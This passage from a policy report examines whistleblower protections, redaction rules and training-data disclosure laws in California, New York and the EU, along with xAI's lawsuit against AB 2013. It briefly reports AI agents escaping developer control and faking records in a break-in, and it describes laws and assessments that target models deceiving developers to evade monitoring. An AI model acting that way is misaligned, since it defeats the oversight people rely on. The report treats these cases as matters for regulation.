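OpenAI had faced similar disputes in 2024. That April, Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Again, it was unclear what information they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI had dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz notes that the company did tell Aschenbrenner exactly which action he was dismissed for.

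The next month, a dispute arose over the agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to promise never to disparage the company. Unlike a confidentiality agreement, a non-disparagement agreement forbids even criticism that reveals no secrets. Neither security nor competition justifies that, so its main purpose is to protect the company's reputation.

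After press coverage, Altman said OpenAI had removed the clauses that let it revoke stock options and required silence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. But in July, whistleblowers told the US securities regulator that OpenAI's severance and confidentiality agreements might illegally penalize staff who went to federal authorities. Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024) quotes OpenAI's response that its policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency.

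In June 2024, between these events, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal. One signatory, Jacob Hilton, credited OpenAI for changing its exit agreements. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reports his warning that staff might still fear being "fired and sued for damages" for disclosing something.

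### What California's SB 53 protects

California answered part of this complaint in September 2025. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the state's Labor Code, which protect certain disclosures about danger even when no one has broken a law. A developer of the largest AI models may not retaliate against a covered employee for giving such information to:

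- the California Attorney General
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

The list does not include outside evaluators or journalists. The sections do not define "federal authority," so it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts.

The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information shows either that the developer has violated the state's AI transparency act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50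 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

These sections do not cover an engineer who discovers a danger by chance but whose job does not involve safety incidents. Older California law still protects that engineer if they are an employee and report a legal violation to the government.

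Korbak's conversations with METR would not qualify, but his warnings inside OpenAI might. If he sued, he would first have to show that the warnings met these conditions and were more likely than not a contributing factor in his dismissal. The case could fail at this stage, because a general warning that models are becoming harder to monitor might be too broad to count as a specific danger. If he succeeded, OpenAI would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. That would probably require showing a court the breach it has declined to describe in public.

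SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the person who made a report every month on its investigation, and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused. Staff can raise problems this way without revealing secrets to outsiders, but they still depend on the company to act.

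SB 53 gives employees no protected way to pass information to an outside evaluator. The Attorney General may share employees' reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or security. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and from 2027 the Attorney General will publish only an anonymized annual summary. An employee who sees that METR has misunderstood a safety test could tell the Attorney General, but SB 53 would not protect them for telling METR.

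A narrower protection could cover conversations with evaluators the company has admitted under a confidentiality agreement. The company would already have vetted these people, so the security objection would be weaker than for an outside group chosen by the employee. A federal bill on AI whistleblowers would cover former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

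### The contracts with outside assessors

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to abandon its promise to outside evaluators. It did not abandon the promise, but on November 16 it announced agreements that gave evaluators much less than employee-like access. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Assessor | Subject | Notable limit |
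|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for misbehavior | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
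| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Mainly informs OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine discloses that its publisher is suing OpenAI, but the article takes these terms from Apollo's own announcement.

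The terms for talking to staff are restrictive, but clearer than the rules the three researchers allegedly broke. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back.

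OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but not an unlisted employee who has noticed a problem and doesn't want managers to know who reported it.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumor. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the summer monitoring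 exercise because readers can learn that something is missing. However, they do not reveal what an employee was afraid to tell Apollo.

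## What California, New York and the European Union let developers redact

Apollo can tell readers how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions only because its agreement with OpenAI allows it to. California's SB 53 requires developers themselves to account for some redactions. It makes them publish documents about catastrophic risk and limits what they may remove. The law, which also protects certain employees who report dangers, took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York will have similar rules a year later. In the European Union, by contrast, the regulator reads much more than the public does.

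### What SB 53 makes developers publish

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The text that the California Legislature passed requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

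Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model. Much of the report is basic information, such as the languages the model supports. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

The word "summaries" gives developers a lot of freedom. A company can report that its model did badly on a test of weapons knowledge and leave out how the test worked. Because this omission doesn't count as a redaction, the company doesn't have to explain it. SB 53 also doesn't require a public report on a model that stays inside the company, such as the unreleased one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

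Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule may discourage some abuse of redactions. For example, if a company blacked out only its bad results, the remaining text could mislead readers even if every sentence in it was true.

### Grounds for redaction

A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect:

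- its trade secrets
- its cybersecurity
- public safety
- the national security of the United States

It may also redact whatever federal or state law requires it to.

The list includes both security confidentiality and competitive secrecy. It does not include embarrassment or fear of lawsuits, so a company cannot lawfully redact a passage for those reasons alone. But SB 53 does not define "trade secret," and the usual definition is broad enough to cover much information that a company might also find embarrassing.

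Under California's SB 53, protecting trade secrets is as valid a reason to redact as protecting public safety. Developers may make any redaction necessary to protect a trade secret, however badly the public needs the information, and nobody has to weigh the two interests. The National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, can publish an airline's trade secrets to protect health and safety. METR's voluntary reviews of Anthropic's redactions do include a balancing test.

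The developer must describe the "character and justification" of what it redacts, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

There is no well-documented case of a developer redacting a passage expressly under SB 53. The closest example is Anthropic's early 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which has five footnoted redactions. That report went far beyond the summaries the law requires, so the law's redaction rule may not have applied to it. If it did, the footnote about public safety would fit California's list of permitted reasons well. Redacting the passage that METR considered commercially sensitive, but not intellectual property, would be harder to justify because sensitive business information is not on the list. Anthropic would have had to argue that the passage was a trade secret.

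The lack of examples is weak evidence of how open developers are, because they can leave a secret out of a draft instead of redacting it.

### The confidential channel

Some information goes only to the state. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The term covers four kinds of event:

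- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last kind does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

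The short reporting form covers the date, a plain description of the event, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are the only routine information the state gets about unreleased models, and they contain much less than METR received from four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

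The public cannot obtain any of these reports through California's public-records law. Lawmakers exempted the reports on the grounds that they might contain information that could threaten public safety or hinder the response to an incident. But the exemption covers whole reports, including any parts that would be safe to publish.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI legislation, also requires annual summaries of incidents. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Even a count of incidents would help outsiders judge how much they are not seeing, but the count will include only events that meet the law's narrow definition.

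### Whether California can demand the missing text

SB 53 does not give the state a right to read what a developer has redacted. Shortly before California's governor signed it, the legal scholar Julius Hattingh compared bills from four states and found that all but California's let the attorney general ask for the unredacted document.

Only the Attorney General can sue to enforce the law, and a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. He could argue that a document with an unnecessary redaction does not comply, but he would need a reason to suspect the redaction without having seen the text under it. The five-year retention rule is useful because it preserves the evidence for an investigator who has some other power to demand it.

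Attorney General Rob Bonta used his subpoena power after the Hugging Face break-in. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that he had served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29. According to the state's later lawsuit, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications." SB 53 would not justify those redactions, because its redaction rules apply only to documents that developers publish. OpenAI would need another legal basis to withhold text from an investigator.

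California filed that lawsuit on November 16. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, although it had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It is not public how many of those episodes, if any, OpenAI reported as critical safety incidents. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

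California sued OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Neither claim was brought under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so the state could in principle use a violation of SB 53 to support its claim under that law. The state accuses OpenAI of ignoring its internal policies, and SB 53 penalizes large developers that do not follow their published frameworks.

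The older laws have practical advantages for the state. It wants court orders and the return of any improper profits, but SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty. The state would also have difficulty proving that the break-in was a critical safety incident, since nobody is known to have been hurt. It could argue that the agents' faked records were deception, but it would have to show that this deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

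In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's own framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. In August, it asked California to add rules to the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

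### New York's retreat from regulator access

New York lawmakers originally took a stricter approach in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which they passed in June 2025. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces that version, which also let developers redact trade secrets from the safety protocols they published. But developers had to show the state's attorney general and homeland security division, on request, a copy with only the redactions that federal law required.

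That version also covered some evidence that never appears in a report. Developers had to record their safety tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. They could not knowingly make materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents the act required. They had to keep the full protocol for as long as the model was in use, plus five years.

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to rewrite much of it, and she signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026.

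The new text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's redaction rule almost word for word. It removes the attorney general's right to the fuller version, as well as the rules on omissions and repeatable tests. Developers still may not make false or misleading statements.

New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Developers have 72 hours after determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California gives them 15 days after they discover the incident. A company that suspects an incident but is still investigating may therefore have to report to New York well before it reports to California. New York's reports are also exempt from public-records requests, and the first anonymized annual summary is not due until 2028.

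The biggest difference is a new office, funded by large developers, in New York's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm analysis, notes that California gave no state agency comparably broad power to make rules. The New York office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks and to provide more information after an incident. This could restore some of the access that lawmakers removed, although the act does not specify whether the frameworks would be unredacted.

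Both states' laws may also face a federal challenge. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes New York's separate standard as in tension with the administration's push for a single federal law.

### More for the regulator in Europe

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission and national authorities to protect the trade secrets, source code and security information they receive while enforcing the act. It does not regulate what developers may redact. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The article allows for the exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive, such as the one protecting people who reveal misconduct in the public interest.

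Because EU officials have to keep developers' secrets, the EU can expect developers to tell them more. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. The safety and security chapter is for developers of models that pose "systemic" risks. The act presumes that a model poses such risks if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers that sign the code give the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework. They also give it a report on each model, normally by the time of release, redacted only where national security law requires it.

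The public receives much less. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. California's duty to publish doesn't depend on such necessity, so the public may be entitled to more in California than in Europe, even though the European regulator is entitled to more than California's.

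The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A company that has not signed must still comply with the AI Act and find another way to show that it does. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models itself and imposing fines.

| | California | New York from 2027 | New York's earlier version | European Union |
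|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the regulator read the unredacted document? | SB 53 gives no such right | Possibly, if the new office requires it | Yes, on request | Yes, from companies that signed the code |
| Deadline for a first incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $10 million, then $30 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

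For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a 3% fine is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. The largest developers could easily treat a California penalty as a cost of keeping a valuable secret.

Europe's system depends on the regulator being competent, which the public cannot easily check. For example, the Commission refused to give the date of OpenAI's report on the German programming site, so outsiders could not tell whether the company was late or the Commission was slow to act.

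### One safety test under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer invents a quick way to estimate whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer gives the model laboratory instructions containing deliberate mistakes and counts how many it finds, instead of running a long study with volunteers. A rival could copy the test from that description alone. The developer's new model finds few mistakes, so the company concludes that the risk is low. A biologist who knew how the test worked might object that a model can be bad at spotting other people's mistakes and still write good instructions of its own.

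In California, the company could report that a proprietary test had found a low risk. If its published documents described the test, it could redact the description and note that the passage explained a test method and was a trade secret. The biologist would never learn enough to object, and neither would the state unless an investigator had a reason to demand the text.

The result would be the same in New York from January 2027, unless the new office made a rule giving itself access. Under the earlier version of the RAISE Act, the attorney general could have asked for the full protocol, which had to describe the testing procedure in detail, and shown it to an expert. But nothing required the attorney general to do so.

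In Europe, a company that had signed the code would have to explain the test to the AI Office, whose scientists might notice the flaw and ask for a better test. The biologist still wouldn't see that explanation, and neither would other developers who might be relying on similar tests. If the AI Office missed the flaw, few other people could find it.

All three sets of rules rightly let the company withhold the laboratory instructions, which might help someone make a weapon if the mistakes in them were corrected. Outsiders could judge the test from its basic idea without seeing the instructions. The company's reason for hiding the idea is purely commercial, but California and New York let it redact the idea on the same terms as the instructions.

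### Hattingh's two proposals

Hattingh proposed two changes that would treat the idea and the instructions differently. One would bar a developer from using trade secrecy to withhold information that is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still withhold such information for security reasons and redact less important trade secrets. In the example, the company would probably have to publish the idea of the test but not the instructions.

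The other is a procedure for contesting redactions:

1. The developer sends its redactions and its reasons for them to the attorney general.
2. The attorney general checks them against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can defend the redaction or offer another way to inform the public.
4. The developer publishes the resulting version.

Letting the developer offer an alternative could be valuable. The company in the example might publish how closely its new test had matched full volunteer studies of earlier models. That would give readers some evidence of whether the test worked without revealing the test to rivals.

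Both proposals have precedents. Hattingh points out that California's Public Resources Code already exempts certain health and safety data from trade secrecy. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals may require companies to justify their secrecy claims, and members of the public can petition to have those claims challenged.

Hattingh argues that the limit would place little burden on developers. Unless the attorney general objected, he says, it would matter only when a company itself concluded that the public needed to know a secret, that it could not inform the public in another way and that no other ground for redaction applied. He adds that companies would remain largely free to decide what to put in their frameworks. This is a good answer about the burden, but a company that expected to lose an argument over a redaction could use that freedom to leave the information out from the start,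 and the attorney general would have nothing to contest. New York's original ban on misleading omissions would have helped to prevent this.

A company might also spend less on inventing safety tests if it had to reveal them to its rivals. This is a real drawback, but it justifies secrecy less for safety tests than for most trade secrets, because rivals that copy a better test may make their own models safer. If they copied a better training method instead, the inventor would lose and the public might gain little.

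The attorney general's staff may not be able to tell whether a test is truly secret, or whether the public needs to know about it. Files of unredacted secrets would also attract thieves. Hattingh suggests that an independent administrative body could do the reviews instead. He doubts that private auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle disputed claims, which also counts against using evaluators such as METR for this.

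Companies could also argue that forced disclosure takes their property unconstitutionally, which is why Hattingh wanted states to set limits before developers came to expect secrecy. Neither California nor New York adopted his public-interest limit or his procedure. New York's new office might be able to create a procedure by regulation, but it probably could not impose the limit, because the act itself gives developers the right to redact trade secrets and only lawmakers can change the act.

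## xAI's lawsuit over training-data disclosure

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California on December 29, 2025, arguing that forced disclosure takes its property. The suit challenges Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. Unlike SB 53, this law has no exception for trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime." The harm xAI describes would come from rivals, so the case concerns competitive secrecy and involves almost no security argument.

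### What developers must publish

AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems that developers have released to Californians since January 1, 2022, whatever the size of the company. Each developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets. The twelve required topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces, cover:

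- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the types of data, how they serve the system's purpose, and roughly how many data points there are
- whether the data include copyrighted, personal or aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- whether and why it cleaned or modified them
- when it collected the data and first used them
- whether it used synthetic data

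The law exempts some systems for security, aviation and national defense. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

### Why xAI objects

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives legal data as an example of what a rival could learn. Many developers might collect rulings from court websites. One that also used the Government Publishing Office's collection could train a better legal model, and a competitor that heard about this source would immediately go and get it. xAI claims trade secrets in its sources, the sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them.

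The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation." xAI argues that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets outright, because the right to keep others out is what makes a trade secret property. Alternatively, it argues that the law is a regulatory taking, meaning that it burdens the secrets so heavily that California must pay for them. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) writes that he knows of no one who has won an outright taking claim over a trade secret. He adds that a company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how.

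xAI also argues that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. It relies partly on a case that Musk's social media company X won in 2024. There, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, applied its strictest test to a state law requiring reports on content moderation. Finally, xAI calls AB 2013 too vague, since a "high-level summary" could be 100 words or 100 pages long.

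As a precaution, xAI has posted a short disclosure that it says reveals no trade secrets, but it fears that California will demand more. A more specific summary could also help copyright owners find out whether xAI used their work. That may be another reason for xAI to resist, though the company does not cite it.

### The rulings so far

California responds that AB 2013 requires only factual and commercial information and no trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026).

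On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that he accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims "generalized" and "abstract." The company had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'. Mondaq adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent difficulty.

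Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, meaning information that helps customers choose a product. The First Amendment protects such speech less strongly. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, but did not find it likely. He also found that the law was probably clear enough, noting that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint.

xAI could answer Bernal's objection about trade secrets by showing him the details in confidence. Its motion cites court orders that protect AI training data during lawsuits, including one in a case against OpenAI, so it knows that this is possible.

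Instead, xAI appealed, and Bernal paused the case in his court. The Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared skeptical of xAI and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate. But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The court had not ruled by November 28, and developers still have to publish their summaries.

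### Monsanto's pesticide studies

The property claim depends heavily on the Supreme Court's ruling about Monsanto's pesticide data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental studies that it submitted to the government to register its products. In 1978, Congress authorized the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to release such studies, and Monsanto sued.

Justice Blackmun (1984), in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, wrote for the Court that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets that state law recognizes as property. Whether publication would take that property depended on when Monsanto had submitted each study:

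| Date of submission | What the law provided at the time | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing on disclosing safety studies | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Companies could mark trade secrets, which the government promised to protect | Possibly |
| After September 30, 1978 | The EPA could release the studies | No |

The Court asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, meaning good reason to count on the law to keep its studies secret when it invested in them and handed them over. Courts weigh this along with the economic damage to the company and the character of the government's action, including its public purpose.

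The Court held that the trial judge had been wrong to block publication of the studies from the middle period, because Monsanto could seek compensation from the federal government afterwards. The ruling is often misdescribed as a ban on publishing those studies.

The Court reasoned that Monsanto, as part of a heavily regulated industry, could not count on its earliest studies staying secret. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed in a partial dissent, a passage of which is on the O'Connor Institute website. She pointed out that the industry was no less regulated after 1972, when the Court thought Monsanto could expect secrecy. Her objection matters for AI, which had few AI-specific rules when xAI started work in 2023.

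### Tobacco ingredients

In 1996, Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity. The state could publish a list if doing so "could reduce risks to public health." A federal appeals court struck down the law on December 2, 2002, even though the state had not promised the companies secrecy.

Judge Torruella (2002), in *312 F3d 24 Philip Morris Incorporated v. F Reilly*, explains that the tobacco companies could not copy each other's products even after analyzing their chemistry, but that an ordered list of ingredients would have made copying much easier. Texas collected similar lists without publishing the trade secrets in them, and the companies never challenged its law. Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002) summarizes the court's view that the harm from losing the secrets outweighed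 any speculative gains for public health.

The decision has limited value to xAI as precedent. Two of the three judges voted to strike down the law, but Holland & Knight (2004) notes that one of them agreed only with the result, using a different analysis. The decision also does not bind the Ninth Circuit, because it came from another regional appeals court.

### What xAI could have expected

The Supreme Court sorted Monsanto's studies by date. Doing the same with xAI's models gives a mixed answer:

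| Model | First release | Status of AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | Not yet introduced |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Before the legislature |
| Grok-3 and Grok-4 | February and July 2025 | Signed into law |
| Later models | From 2026 | In force |

xAI's claim is strongest for Grok-1. The company began developing its models in early 2023, months before lawmakers introduced the bill, and it cannot now avoid the duty by choosing not to release Grok-1 in California. By the time it released Grok-3, it knew what the state would require. However, a summary of a newer model's data could still expose a source that xAI found in 2023.

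Even in 2023, xAI may have had little reason to count on secrecy. Hattingh points out that California already required disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides, and that no legal tradition protected general summaries of AI training data. In his view, a company in such a new industry should have expected regulation. xAI replies that state and federal law already protected trade secrets in every industry. The tobacco decision supports xAI on this point, because the court inferred an expectation of secrecy from legal history, even without a promise of it.

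The economic damage depends on how much detail California requires. OpenAI's summary mentions public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A rival could probably do little with that. On appeal, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect, which is more plausible if the account names particular websites or suppliers.

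xAI also argues that AB 2013 serves no public purpose because it mainly benefits competitors. *Monsanto* makes that argument difficult. The pesticide law let later applicants rely on Monsanto's studies, and the Court still found a public use, partly because the law would spare companies from repeating costly research. Overall, xAI's property claim looks weak against a general summary. It would be much stronger if California demanded the names of specific sources for the earliest Grok models.

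### When a promise outlives its purpose

Under *Monsanto*, publishing information can be expensive for a government if an earlier one promised to keep it secret. That is why Hattingh wanted laws like SB 53 to limit trade-secret redactions from the start.

Suppose a developer spends $20 million in 2027 on a new test for biological weapons risk and lawfully redacts the method. After an accident in 2030, California requires companies to publish all such methods. The developer could argue that it had invested while the law guaranteed secrecy, much as Monsanto did between 1972 and 1978. The state could probably apply its new rule to tests invented after 2030, but it might have to compensate the developer for this one.

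The comparison is imperfect because Monsanto gave its studies to the government, whereas SB 53 lets a developer keep the redacted text to itself. The confidential incident reports that developers file with California are more like Monsanto's studies.

Hattingh thinks SB 53 is less vulnerable than AB 2013 to a lawsuit like xAI's, partly because it exempts trade secrets. But that exemption would also help a company challenge a stricter law later. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by limiting the promise of confidentiality from the start. If a law kept incident reports confidential for five years, or until publication became necessary to prevent serious harm, a company that filed one could hardly claim to have expected permanent secrecy.

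### Benefits, payment and general descriptions

A state can offer developers something in return for disclosure. Monsanto submitted data in return for permission to sell its pesticides, and the Court held that voluntarily submitting data on known terms was not a taking. Hattingh mentions a proposed federal law that would give AI developers some protection from liability if they made public disclosures. Developers could redact trade secrets only if the secrets were unrelated to the product's safety.

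Access to the state's market may not be enough of a benefit. The tobacco court held that Massachusetts could not make companies give up their secrets in order to sell a legal product. California would have a stronger case if it offered developers something they did not already have, such as protection from certain lawsuits.

Alternatively, the state could pay developers for their secrets, although AB 2013 provides no way to do so. The pesticide law made some of Monsanto's competitors pay. For 15 years after a company submitted certain studies, a later applicant could rely on them if it offered to compensate that company. This was practical because the EPA knew who was relying on which study. It would be hard to tell which AI developer had copied another's choice of data, so the state would have to pay, and it would first need to work out what the secret was worth.

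The easiest approach is to require only general descriptions, as California says AB 2013 does. The pesticide law was more precise. It opened safety studies to people who qualified to receive them but kept manufacturing processes secret unless the EPA found disclosure necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. It also barred the agency from giving the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the submitter's consent. An AI law could similarly release sensitive training facts to independent researchers but withhold them from rival developers.

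### Which training facts bear on safety

xAI correctly points out that AB 2013 doesn't require developers to warn the public about dangers. It argues that test results tell people more than lists of data do. That is often true, but xAI scored zero for its disclosures on both risks and safeguards in the 2025 transparency index.

Knowing the sources of training data can also matter. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) write in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind an early image generator because they could inspect it. (Rashkovich is also a lawyer for groups supporting California in the case.) A summary would not have revealed the material, but people could have identified other models trained on the dataset if those models' summaries had named it rather than saying only "public internet data".

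AB 2013 does not specifically require developers to disclose whether a model was trained on dangerous biology research. A developer that removed papers on making viruses more contagious could mention this when explaining why it cleaned its data, but "we filter for quality and safety" might satisfy the law. It would be more useful for the developer to state which categories of material it removed and how much of that material the filter missed, which it could do without naming its sources.

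An outside reviewer would have to check such a statement carefully. If the reviewer read 3,000 documents at random and found nothing dangerous, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one document in 1,000 was dangerous. In a dataset of a billion documents, that could still leave nearly a million dangerous ones. It would be better to search the dataset for a list of papers known to be dangerous and publish only the share of them that remained. The list should stay secret, since an attacker could use it to find out what to read.

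AB 2013 also does not require developers to disclose whether a model was trained on the tests used to grade it. Hattingh lists this among the risks that training-data disclosures could help outsiders assess. For example, a model that answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly scores 80%. If 200 of the questions were in its training data and it got 190 of those right, it answered only 610 of the other 800 correctly, or about 76%. The developer could publish the number of overlapping questions and the scores with and without them, and a rival would learn little except that the training data included questions from a known test.

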